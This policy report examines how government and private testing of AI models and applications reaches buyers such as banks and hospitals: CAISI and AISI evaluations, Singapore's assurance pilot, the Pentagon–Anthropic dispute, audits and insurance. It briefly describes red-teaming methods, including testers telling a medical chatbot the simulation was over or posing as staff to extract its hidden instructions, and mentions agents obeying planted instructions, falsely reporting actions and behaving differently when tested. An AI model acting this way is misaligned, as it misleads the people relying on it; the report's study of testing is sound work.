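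In the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, such as filters around the model, when it measured capabilities. It left them on for the hijacking and misuse tests, so those results describe the versions that the public can use. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 without extra filters in every test, as a company would if it installed the model on its own servers and added none.

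A bank that hosted GLM-5.2 itself could therefore learn a good deal from the hijacking results, but it would still have to test the model with its own prompt, documents and tools. CAISI warns that tests of the model through Z.ai or another hosting company could come out differently, so the results might not apply to a bank that bought access that way. Anyone who hosts an open-weight model can also remove its trained refusals, so a vendor's modified copy could be less safe than the one CAISI tested.

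### Whether the results reach a purchase

The clearest link between CAISI and purchasing is its agreement with GSA. According to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026), the two will produce guidelines for testing systems before deployment and tools for measuring them afterwards. These could help an agency test its own benefits assistant, but the agency wouldn't learn from them which models have done badly in CAISI's tests.

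Buyers can read some of AISI's findings in developers' system cards. Transformer reports that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's cards for its Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. OMB requires federal agencies to request a system card when they buy a language model. An American contracting officer may therefore receive British test results, but the developer decides how much of them to include.

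Bank examiners, insurance regulators and the bodies that oversee American hospitals don't appear to ask whether either institute has tested a model. When an AM Best analyst cited AISI's research to insurance regulators in August, he used it to illustrate a general risk.

In 2026 the Trump administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, and it delayed GPT-5.6 before approving it. CAISI seems to have tested at least one of the Anthropic models days before it went offline, but Transformer concludes that the evaluations had little influence and attributes the outcome to a struggle among the president's advisers. A bank that lost access to a model this way could not infer that the model had failed a behavioral test.

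### Why the institutes don't certify products

Neither institute's stated role includes approving products. NIST describes CAISI as industry's main contact in government for testing, joint research and best practices. AISI says its job is to find potential risks before models reach the public. The institutes have little legal power beyond these roles, since their access to models is largely voluntary and Executive Order 14409 does not authorize mandatory approval.

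The institutes' warnings about their own results are also an argument against a certificate. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely its agents' behavior is in other contexts, and CAISI says its scores may not carry over to other hosts. A government certificate might lead a bank to skip tests of its own prompt and tools, and it would be out of date after the next model update. If an AI company could lose its sales to banks by failing a test, it might stop lending unreleased models to the institutes, which would then miss their best chance to find a danger early.

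Critics accept much of this but still want the results published. Senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let CAISI continue, arguing that its findings on DeepSeek helped businesses avoid unsafe models (Budd, 2026). The senior Democrat on the House committee on China complained in a letter that CAISI had stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models (Khanna, 2026). The Associated Press compares model testing with car safety, where a federal agency crash-tests cars with dummies and publishes the data.

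The public can use crash data without treating it as a promise that nobody will be hurt. An institute could likewise publish how often each commercial model followed planted instructions, along with the test date, the model version and the safeguards in place. A bank could use those figures to draw up a shortlist and then test the finalists itself. The institute can keep the attacks secret, since publishing them could help criminals.

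Independence is a harder problem. CAISI's staff now report informally to a White House office, according to the Associated Press, and critics fear that officials could alter or play down findings to suit the industry. Supporters say closer ties to the White House could bring the center more prominence and money. The Department of Commerce also expects the center to represent American interests against burdensome foreign regulation, which could conflict with publishing poor test results for an American company.

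CAISI could publish scores without relying on developers to cooperate. For the GLM-5.2 comparison, it tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud services, and it ran the hijacking and misuse tests with the same safeguards that the public gets. It could test the models that banks and hospitals already buy in the same way, and reserve its voluntary agreements for models that are not yet on sale.

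## Singapore's trials of independent testing for deployed AI applications

In February 2025, Singapore's media regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), and its nonprofit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which paired organizations that had built generative AI into their work with outside firms that specialize in testing it. This approach is closer to what a regulated buyer needs than that of the American and British institutes, which mostly test models without the prompts, documents and tools that a particular bank or hospital adds.

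### How the pilot worked

Seventeen organizations each entered an AI application for testing and 16 testing firms took part, according to the main report by the AI Verify Foundation (2025). About half of the 33 participants were based in Singapore. The 17 "deployers" included the banks Standard Chartered and UOB, Changi General Hospital, Changi Airport, and several software vendors that planned to sell their products to other businesses. Nine applications were in full use and seven more were used by a limited group. In 12 of the 17, a person checked the output as part of the normal workflow.

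The pilot's rules required an outside firm to test the application itself, not just the model inside it, and the testing had to be technical, "not process compliance". Some participants found their own partners, and the foundation matched the others. Each deployer decided which risks mattered most to it, and each pair tested as many of those as it had time for.

IMDA and the foundation did not ask to see the results. That probably helped with recruitment, since few banks would volunteer to show a government body how often their software produces made-up information. But it also means the organizers can't say how many of the 17 applications did well.

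### A bank's draft emails

Standard Chartered submitted a tool that drafts emails to investment clients. The tool combines a client's details and preferences with the bank's market views and the recommendations of an older algorithm, and a relationship manager reviews the draft. The bank chose to test for breaches of its internal rules and for damage to clients' trust. It listed malicious use as a risk category but did not test for it.

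AI Verify Foundation's *Wealth Relationship Manager Client Engagement Mail* (2025) describes how the accounting firm PwC tested a bank's tool for drafting client emails. The bank supplied 20 invented customers with two draft emails for each, and the bank and PwC then created more, including unusual cases. PwC measured how often a draft contradicted the input data or added information that was not in it. To check robustness, it compared several drafts written from the same inputs using cosine similarity, a score from −1 to 1 for how alike two texts are. It also turned the tool's system prompt into a checklist, which included avoiding words that promise a return. A second language model judged what percentage of the items each draft met, and human experts scored a sample to check that model's judgments.

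A draft could score well on PwC's tests and still contain a serious error. Two emails that differ only in whether a fund "may" or "will" recover would get a high similarity score, although the second makes a promise the bank can't keep. A draft that meets 19 of 20 requirements scores 95%, even if the one it breaks is the ban on promises. Bank staff also ran the tool themselves and passed the drafts to PwC, which had to trust that nobody had replaced a bad draft with a better one.

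The findings are confidential. The case study says only that they showed the tool's "strengths and ambiguities" and would guide its development, so outsiders can't tell how often the drafts were wrong or whether the bank changed anything.

### A hospital's colonoscopy summaries

Changi General Hospital gave more detail about its application, which reads a patient's colonoscopy and tissue reports, extracts eight facts such as the number and size of polyps, and uses American guidelines to recommend when the patient should return. The hospital hoped to use it widely without having a person verify every summary. It worried about wrong facts and unsafe recommendations, and doubted the open-source accuracy score it had been using to check the summaries.

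According to AI Verify Foundation's *Medical Report Summarisation* (2025), the consulting firm SoftServe replaced that single score with separate checks on about 100 anonymized past reports, for which medical experts had supplied the right answers. One check compared the eight extracted facts with the experts' facts, and another compared the recommendations. SoftServe also wrote the guidelines as ordinary computer code to check whether a recommendation followed from the facts the model had extracted.

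The scores are confidential here too, but SoftServe disclosed that the application sometimes gave the right recommendation after getting a fact wrong. This can happen because different findings lead to the same advice. Under the guidelines, a patient with six small adenomas (a type of polyp) should generally return in three years, and so should a patient with a single adenoma of 10 millimeters or more. If a patient has six adenomas, one of them large, and the model counts only four, it will still recommend three years. The same miscount in a patient with six small ones could delay the next examination by up to two years. A hospital that checked only the final recommendation would mark the first case as correct and have no warning that the second could happen.

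SoftServe also found that extracting facts one at a time seemed much more accurate than extracting all eight at once. It suggested that the application quote the text behind each fact and send low-confidence cases to a person. The case study does not say whether the hospital adopted these ideas. The only change it reports is that the hospital altered its prompt slightly to output the facts in a format a computer could compare. SoftServe therefore tested a configuration very close, but not identical, to the deployed one.

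### What participants learned about testing

Choosing what to test was harder than many participants had expected. Martin Saerbeck of the testing firm Aiquris called running tests and computing numbers "the easy part". Some pairs narrowed down a long list of known AI risks, an approach that suits a bank that may have to justify its choices to a regulator. Others started with what could hurt their own users. Fourtitude, which makes a customer service chatbot for public agencies and utilities in Malaysia, worried about offending religious and racial sensitivities there, a risk that a standard American benchmark would probably miss.

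Testers could also mean different things by the same familiar metric. The AI Verify Foundation gives the example of "faithfulness", which may mean that the source supports an answer or only that the source doesn't contradict it. If a bank's leaflet says that students pay no monthly fee and the chatbot adds that pensioners don't either, the answer fails the first test but passes the second.

Thirteen of the 17 pairs had trouble finding or creating suitable test data. Historical records were scarce and often needed new labels from experts, so many testers generated artificial examples. Most used a few hundred test cases, which is enough to find common faults but not rare ones. If a failure occurs 0.01% of the time, 10,000 independent prompts have only a 63% chance of producing it even once, and reaching 99.99% takes about 92,000. A guest article in the pilot's report, by a co-founder of the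 testing firm Guardrails AI, is too optimistic in claiming that about 10,000 prompts will catch such a failure with 99.99% confidence.

The foundation also advises testers to look inside an application, as SoftServe did, and considers this necessary for agents. Advai tested a scam-checking service called CheckMate and refined its attacks by studying how the service passed work from one step to the next. This requires the deployer's cooperation, because an outsider with only a chat window could not see those steps.

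Testers used language models as judges in 13 or 14 of the 17 cases, and human reviewers about as often. The foundation considers model judges unavoidable for qualities such as tone, but tells testers to calibrate them against experts. SoftServe mostly didn't need model judges, because answers such as the number of polyps are either right or wrong.

### Misuse, but not deception

Some pairs did test resistance to misuse. AI Verify Foundation's *FinMate* (2025) covers an assistant that the software company Tookitaki sells to financial institutions for investigating possible money laundering. The testing firm Resaro gave it 400 alerts to summarize, 100 of them in Mandarin and 100 with deliberate errors such as negative ages. Resaro also sent the assistant's chatbot 300 questions, some of them written as if by an investigator who was breaking the rules, for example by asking for another customer's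 personal information or for tips on closing alerts automatically. This threat is realistic because an employee who helps launder money would already have a login.

Tookitaki published no scores. Resaro's *Evaluating Accuracy and Preventing Misuse in a GenAI Anti-Money Laundering Assistant* says the testing helped confirm that controls were "airtight", which a few hundred questions can't establish. More usefully, Resaro also reports that the same language model could pass or fail tests for invented facts depending on the prompt and the subject matter of the system it was part of. Resaro worked in Tookitaki's test environment with artificial data, so a bank that bought FinMate would still have to test its own installation.

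According to AI Verify Foundation, the French firm PRISM Eval attacked Changi Airport's public chatbot with an automated tool that repeatedly refined its prompts based on the chatbot's answers. Guardrails AI simulated ordinary travelers and looked for wrong answers and needless refusals. But testers checked security in only about three of the 17 cases, compared with about 15 for inaccuracy.

The pilot's risk categories don't include deception. Tests for invented facts would catch some false statements, but none of the case studies described above checked whether an application gave a false account of its own actions. Only three of the 17 applications used a language model to direct an agent's work, so many had few actions to misreport. FinMate was one of the three. Resaro had access to its log files, so it could have compared what the chatbot said it had looked up with the searches it actually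 ran.

### The sandbox and the starter kit

IMDA and the foundation made the program permanent on 7 July 2025 as the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, according to OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026). MLex's *Singapore announces global AI-assurance sandbox* (2025) reports that they extended it to agents, data leaks and prompt injection, and opened it to regulators of particular industries. A deployer now picks a tester through commercial negotiation. The two have three months to finish the tests and write a case study, which the foundation publishes.

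AI Verify Foundation (2026) reports that the program had supported tests of 30 applications by May 2026. That total seems to include the original 17, since the foundation's *Case Study Compendium* lists 13 new cases for 2026. Growth has therefore been modest, but three earlier deployers returned with new applications, including Changi General Hospital, whose new chatbot answers junior doctors' questions about diagnosis and drug doses.

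One of the new cases gives a clearer account of what changed after testing. A medical school at Nanyang Technological University trains students with a voice chatbot that plays a patient. AI Verify Foundation's *MBBS Clinical Chatbot (Voicebot)* describes how testers from Knovel Engineering told the chatbot that the simulation was over, or posed as quality-control staff and asked for its hidden instructions. The school made fixes and Knovel tested again. The updated chatbot resisted prompt injection better but was less stable in handling English and Chinese. Knovel would have missed this new fault if it had repeated only the tests the chatbot had failed.

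IMDA also publishes a voluntary Starter Kit for testing applications built on language models. The 2025 consultation draft covered four risks. IMDA now lists five, which do not include deception: inaccuracy, biased decisions, undesirable content, data leakage and vulnerability to adversarial prompts.

In May 2026 the government announced a program to accredit testing firms. Pilot participants had asked for one, partly because two testers could reach different conclusions about the same system. Accreditation might also help a hospital identify skilled testers, but it would certify a firm's competence, not the safety of any application the firm tests.

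### The bank supervisor's draft guidelines

Singapore's banks are not obliged to take part in these trials. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), which supervises banks and insurers, published draft guidelines on AI risk management in November 2025. The draft mainly concerns governance. Boards and senior managers would oversee AI risk, and each institution would keep an inventory of its AI, assess how much each use matters, and apply suitable controls from development onwards. The controls include testing, but each institution would choose its own tests, and MAS proposed no common pass mark.

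MAS accepted comments until 31 January 2026 and proposed a 12-month transition after the final version is issued, so banks would not have to be ready before 2027. Like the American OCC, MAS expects testing and leaves the details to the bank. A report from an outside tester could be good evidence under either regime, but neither requires one.

### What the tests cost

The pilot and the sandbox show that an outside firm can test an application much as its users encounter it, within a few months and without access to the model's internals. The private AIUC-1 certificate relies on the same kind of testing. Many of the pilot's participants needed 50 to 100 hours of work in total, but some needed far more:

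| Application | Deployer's time | Tester's time | Computing and model costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Chartered's email drafts | About 100 hours | About 520 hours | A few hundred dollars |
| Changi General Hospital's summaries | About 30 hours for both sides | Included in the 30 hours | Minimal |
| Tookitaki's FinMate | About 30 hours | About 120 hours | About 290 Singapore dollars, with some model use free |
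| The medical school's voice chatbot | About a week | 30 days | Not published |

Nearly all the cost is skilled labor. At an assumed rate of $150 an hour, the bank's test would cost $93,000 and the hospital's $4,500. Standard Chartered and PwC also spent considerable time on contracts and internal risk reviews before they could start. Later tests should be cheaper, because much of PwC's work went into planning and writing custom checks that it could reuse.

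These organizations volunteered, so a company that expected embarrassing results could stay away. Those that joined chose which risks to test, faced no common pass mark, and could keep their scores secret. The published cases are therefore good evidence that such tests are practical, but very weak evidence that the applications are safe. A hospital that wanted to buy FinMate or a similar product would have to ask the vendor for the full test report, and the vendor could refuse.

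## What would make buyers reward safer model behavior

Singapore's trials showed that an outside firm can test an AI application at modest cost, but no vendor had to show customers its scores. Vendors have more reason to pay for such tests, and for the engineering needed to do well on them, if customers reward good results. Buyers reward a property when they bear the loss if it is missing, can measure it before they buy, can compare vendors on it, and can let the result affect which vendor they choose or what they pay.

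Data security meets these conditions fairly well. A bank that leaks customer records pays for lawyers, notices and perhaps a settlement. It can ask every vendor for a SOC 2 report before signing and reject those without one. But a vendor gains little from being much more secure than the auditor requires.

GSA's sale of Grok did not meet the last condition. The agency's leaders kept selling the model after their own staff reported unfavorably on its safety, and the price was already so low, at 42 cents per agency, that a bad score could hardly have reduced it.

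### Who bears the loss

Buyers have the clearest reason to pay for robustness against prompt injection. If a hidden instruction in an uploaded letter leads a bank's agent to send money to a thief, the bank will often have to cover the loss. The bank can also test each product with attacks before choosing one. Comparing vendors' own results is harder because the vendors may have used different attacks.

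Most of the harm from misuse falls on outsiders. A fraudster who gets a bank's chatbot to write a convincing scam text may send it to another bank's customers. The first bank risks some embarrassment, but it probably won't pay the victims. It might prefer a more compliant model, since one that refuses more requests may also turn away honest customers. Better tests alone would not create much demand for misuse resistance, because it is already fairly easy to measure. Lawmakers or courts would have to shift some of the loss to the buyer or the developer, or a supervisor would have to require a minimum standard.

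Deception by a model can harm both the buyer and its customers. If a bank's chatbot falsely reports that it has blocked a card, the customer may lose money, the bank may have to refund it, and the bank's staff no longer have a reliable account of what the system did. The bank therefore has a reason to pay for a more honest model, but few ways to identify one. It can check reported actions against a log, but vendors seldom publish comparable honesty scores, and models can distort test results by behaving differently when they detect that they are being tested.

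### Two vendors compared

Suppose a bank is choosing between two customer-service agents. Vendor A charges $400,000 a year and Vendor B charges $600,000. The figures in this example are invented.

Either agent would meet 2,000 prompt injections a year. A's agent obeys 2% of them and B's obeys 0.5%, and the bank's own controls stop three-quarters of the resulting actions. That leaves 10 damaging incidents a year with A and an average of 2.5 with B. The table adds two other kinds of failure:

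| Failure (invented figures) | Incidents a year: A | Incidents a year: B | Loss per incident | Bank's share | Total loss avoided with B | Bank's loss avoided with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeying an injection | 10 | 2.5 | $20,000 | 100% | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| Helping a fraudster | 300 | 50 | $1,000 | 2% | $250,000 | $5,000 |
| Falsely reporting an action | 200 | 50 | $800 | 50% | $120,000 | $60,000 |
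| Total | | | | | $520,000 | $215,000 |

B costs $200,000 more and prevents $520,000 of harm, so it is the better product for society as a whole. A bank that knew every number in the table would also choose B, because it would come out $15,000 ahead. But a bank that measured only prompt injection would expect B to save it $150,000 and would choose A. Adding a misuse test would raise the expected saving to only $155,000. The bank would switch to B only if it also measured false reports.

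If B cost $250,000 more than A, even a perfectly informed bank would choose A, because better measurement doesn't make the bank pay for losses that fall on other people.

The bank also has to estimate the failure rates from tests. If it tries 200 injections on each agent, it should expect about 4 to succeed against A and 1 against B. But about 12% of the time, chance alone would make B do no better than A. With 1,000 injections each, that would happen well under 1% of the time, provided the test attacks resemble the real ones.

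### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A buyer may also object to a limit that the vendor considers a safety measure. In 2026 the US Defense Department tried to exclude Anthropic from military work after the company refused to drop two limits on how the department could use its Claude models.

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the department used Claude Gov, a set of versions made for national security work. Anthropic's usage policy for the department allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

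In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

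Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, but gave some agencies up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the designation and said no military contractor could do any business with the company.

The department mainly argued that a supplier should not be able to veto lawful military decisions. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had wanted the department to call them in real time to get an exception to a limit. He had also warned in a memo that the company could disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, makes a similar case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business,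 but says a vendor that reserves control over lawful military uses creates operational uncertainty.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also said AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another vendor, which answers part of the complaint about a veto, since a customer who dislikes the terms can leave. But the department gave itself 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, and a military that discovers a disagreement during a war may not have that long.

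### Two rulings and a pending petition

Hegseth made the designation under two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* traces most of the steps in the Washington case, and Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports the latest filing:

| Date in 2026 | California district court | D.C. Circuit, an appeals court in Washington |
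|---|---|---|
| 9 March | Anthropic sues | Anthropic sues |
| 26 March | Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocks the government's actions | |
| 8 April | | The court declines to suspend the designation |
| 27 August | Lin rules for Anthropic on most claims | |
| 25 September | | The court upholds the designation, 2–1 |
| 13 October | | Anthropic asks the full court to rehear the case |
| 18 November | | The administration opposes a rehearing |

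Neither court said the department had to buy Claude. In her March order, Lin (2026) wrote that the department could move to other AI providers as long as it did so lawfully. She objected to the much broader punishment. In August she found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a chance to respond, and applied a law about sabotage by an adversary too broadly.

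Lin also found the government's conduct hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. A day after Hegseth formally designated the company, Michael emailed Amodei about new contract language and said they were "very close here". According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*, Lin concluded that the department's risk assessment was based on a "core misunderstanding" of the technology, which Anthropic could easily have corrected.

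The D.C. Circuit was interpreting a broader law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority counted training restrictions into Claude as manipulation by Anthropic, even without a bad motive. The majority said the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

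The majority also found that Hegseth had acted because the contract talks failed, not because of what Anthropic said in public. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson disagreed about the law, writing that it does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

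As of 20 November, the designation that the D.C. Circuit upheld remained in force. The department can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work for it, but the ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warns that some contractors may have to find and report where they use Anthropic's products in government work. The law firm says petitions for rehearing usually fail but thinks this one has a better chance because of the dissent and the conflict with the California ruling. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case.

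Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported in September that the Defense Department was quickly moving its classified AI work off Anthropic and had begun to deploy other advanced models tuned for military use. Anthropic says the department's blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*.

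Michael has not softened his position. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) describes an interview in which he blamed terms of service that he said ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. Those restrictions are broader than the two limits the California court said remained in dispute.

### Limits in the contract and limits in the model

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance "a purely contractual limit". The customer had agreed to it, but it did not control what Claude would do. Anthropic could not enforce it technically or see the department's prompts. If an analyst had asked Claude Gov to sort through millions of Americans' messages, the model might have done so, and the department would have broken its agreement.

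A buyer can discover a model's refusals by testing it, unlike limits that exist only in the contract. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic then worked with the agency and its suppliers to make the model usable for the agency's work. A tester could have found those refusals by running typical public health questions. But running thousands of prompts on Claude Gov might not have revealed the ban on surveillance, which a lawyer would find by reading the contract.

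Before the department approves a new Claude model, it and outside cloud providers test the model's behavior by running prompts that imitate real tasks and comparing the answers with baselines and human responses. Anthropic does not supervise these tests. American banking and insurance regulators do not require any check this demanding for a chatbot. Yet the government's record contained no explanation of why such tests would miss the hidden biases or declining performance that Michael warned about.

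Testing could also have narrowed the disagreement about autonomous weapons, because Amodei's objection was partly about how reliably Claude performs. The two sides could have agreed on a set of simulated missions and an acceptable error rate. Testing could not have resolved the surveillance dispute, which was about what the law should allow and who should decide.

The D.C. Circuit's reasoning may still affect how developers train models. If training a model to refuse certain tasks can count as manipulation, a developer that hopes to sell to the military has a reason to train its model to refuse less. The ruling doesn't give it the same reason to make the model easier to hijack, since the military would suffer if an enemy could redirect its agents. This fits the earlier pattern, because the department would benefit from a model that resists hijacking, while limits on surveillance mainly protect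 people outside the contract.

### Independent audits of frontier developers

An auditor with access to a developer's staff and records could tell buyers things they can't find out by testing the product. It could check whether the developer left bad results out of a system card or tested a weaker version than the one it sold. It could also examine how the developer contains dangerous experiments, which would matter to a buyer worried about another Hugging Face breach.

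Brundage and colleagues' *Frontier AI Auditing*, from the auditing research institute AVERI, proposes four AI Assurance Levels. These range from time-limited audits of particular systems to continuous verification that should hold up even if the audited company tries to deceive the auditor. The paper recommends the lowest level as a baseline for frontier developers and the next level as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones.

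The levels would help a buyer compare audits. Two companies may both claim an "independent audit" when one auditor had a week and the other had six months and access to internal records. But a level describes how much confidence the audit supports, not how safe the company is. A thorough audit could find serious problems, so the buyer also needs to see the findings.

Six AI companies promised an outside auditor in the accord they signed with President Trump at the White House on 29 September 2026. The accord is voluntary and not legally enforceable. The audit would help a hospital very little if only the company's board saw the report, so to be useful the auditor would need to publish what it examined and found.

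State lawmakers have also taken up outside audits. Illinois SB 315 concerns audits of frontier developers, and its value to a buyer would depend on how much the auditor had to disclose. California's AB 1405, as drafted in 2025, would have auditors enroll with the state and would give the public a way to report misconduct. A bank could then at least check whether a vendor's auditor had enrolled and whether the state had published anything about that auditor.

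California's SB 813 would have state-approved private bodies certify developers. As introduced in 2025, the bill also gave certified developers a defense against some injury lawsuits. Such a defense would encourage developers to seek certification, but it would also reduce what they lose when a certified model causes harm. If the certifier's tests were weak, developers might have less reason to be careful than before.

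The most serious objection to all these plans is that the developer would probably choose and pay its auditor, as vendors do for SOC 2. Registration doesn't change that. It would be better for developers to pay into a common fund and for a public body to assign auditors for fixed terms. An auditor could then report bad news without losing the client. The public body could face political pressure, as CAISSI's critics fear, so it would need to publish how it makes assignments.

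Cost is a weaker objection to audits for the largest developers. A hypothetical audit costing $5 million a year would take 0.025% of the revenue of a company that brings in $20 billion. A small developer would find it harder to afford, which is a reason to match the depth of the audit to the developer's size and the risks of its models.

Buyers may also be reassured by an audit that never covered their own configuration. Auditors could reduce this risk by stating on the first page of their report which model versions they tested, with which safeguards, and which changes would make the findings out of date.

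### Testing that banks or hospitals share

Forty banks that use the same vendor's agent could split the cost of hiring one firm to test it. A test as large as Standard Chartered's, at the $93,000 estimated earlier, would cost each bank about $2,300, or $9,300 a year if repeated every quarter. A community bank that couldn't afford its own red team might be able to pay that.

The banks would also have more bargaining power. A vendor can refuse one small customer that wants permission to attack its product, but forty customers together might win a testing right like the one in GSA's contract clause. If the same firm tested rival products with the same methods, a bank could compare vendors before buying. The banks would still need legal advice, because competitors that agree to boycott a vendor may break antitrust law. They could avoid much of that risk by sharing the results and letting each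 bank decide for itself.

Pooling data would give hospitals more precise estimates as well as lower costs. If 20 rural hospitals each contributed 21 sepsis cases and an alert caught 140 of the 420, the likely range for its true detection rate would be about 29% to 38%. For a single hospital where the alert caught 7 of 21 cases, the range would be about 17% to 55%. The hospitals would have to use the same definition of sepsis and check that the alert did not perform much worse at one hospital than at the others.

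A pooled result goes out of date when the vendor changes the model. The banks could require notice of each change and have the firm rerun a short set of tests before the new version reaches customers. The full quarterly test would look for new kinds of attack. A vendor that updates its model every week might object, but it could release minor changes together or give customers a stable version for three months.

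Vendors might also train their models to pass the pool's tests. The firm can check for this by keeping some questions secret and writing new ones for each round. Suppose an agent gets 98% of 500 old questions right but only 91% of 500 new ones of the same type and difficulty. A gap that large would almost never occur by chance, so the vendor has probably trained on the old questions or close copies of them. Buyers should then rely on the 91% score.

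Each bank would still have to test what is particular to it, such as its own overdraft fees and payment tools.

### Insurance priced on test results

An insurer could base its premiums on test results, which would make a purchasing department take those results into account. Suppose that, in the example of the two vendors, an insurer offers to cover losses from prompt injection. It tests both agents, estimates the expected loss from each, and adds 40% for its own costs and profit. The bank would pay $280,000 to insure A and $70,000 to insure B. The $210,000 difference is more than B's extra price, so the bank would choose B even if it had never tested either agent itself.

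If the insurer charged the same premium for both, the bank would choose A. The insurance would then give the bank less reason to care about injections, because the insurer would pay for them. Insurance rewards safer model behavior only if the insurer measures that behavior or leaves the bank with a meaningful share of each loss.

A few insurers test AI systems, including AIUC, which tests the agents it certifies. In 2025, the Canadian startup Armilla introduced cover with insurers at Lloyd's of London. Armilla assesses a model before offering a policy, which can pay out if the model later performs much worse. Such a policy could discourage a vendor from replacing a good model with a cheaper one, since the insurer would have the earlier score.

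Other insurers have moved to exclude the risk. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. An exclusion leaves the loss with the buyer, which gives the buyer a reason to be careful but no information about which model is safer. Insurers that neither test nor exclude can add questions about AI to an application form, as cyber insurers have long done with passwords and backups. An applicant who writes "we test for prompt injection" may then pay the same premium whether 1% or 20% of its test attacks succeeded.

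Insurers have good reason to be cautious because they have little history of AI losses to set prices from, and a single attack on a widely used model could produce hundreds of claims in the same week. They can limit how much they insure on any one model and charge more when they have less information about the risk. They would also have to retest the model after updates to keep the premium accurate.

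Liability insurance would do little about misuse as long as the victims have no claim against the bank or the developer. In the example, the bank bears 2% of the loss from scam texts. Even an insurer that measured misuse resistance perfectly would take only about $7,000 off the bank's premium for choosing B, although that choice would prevent $250,000 of harm to other people.
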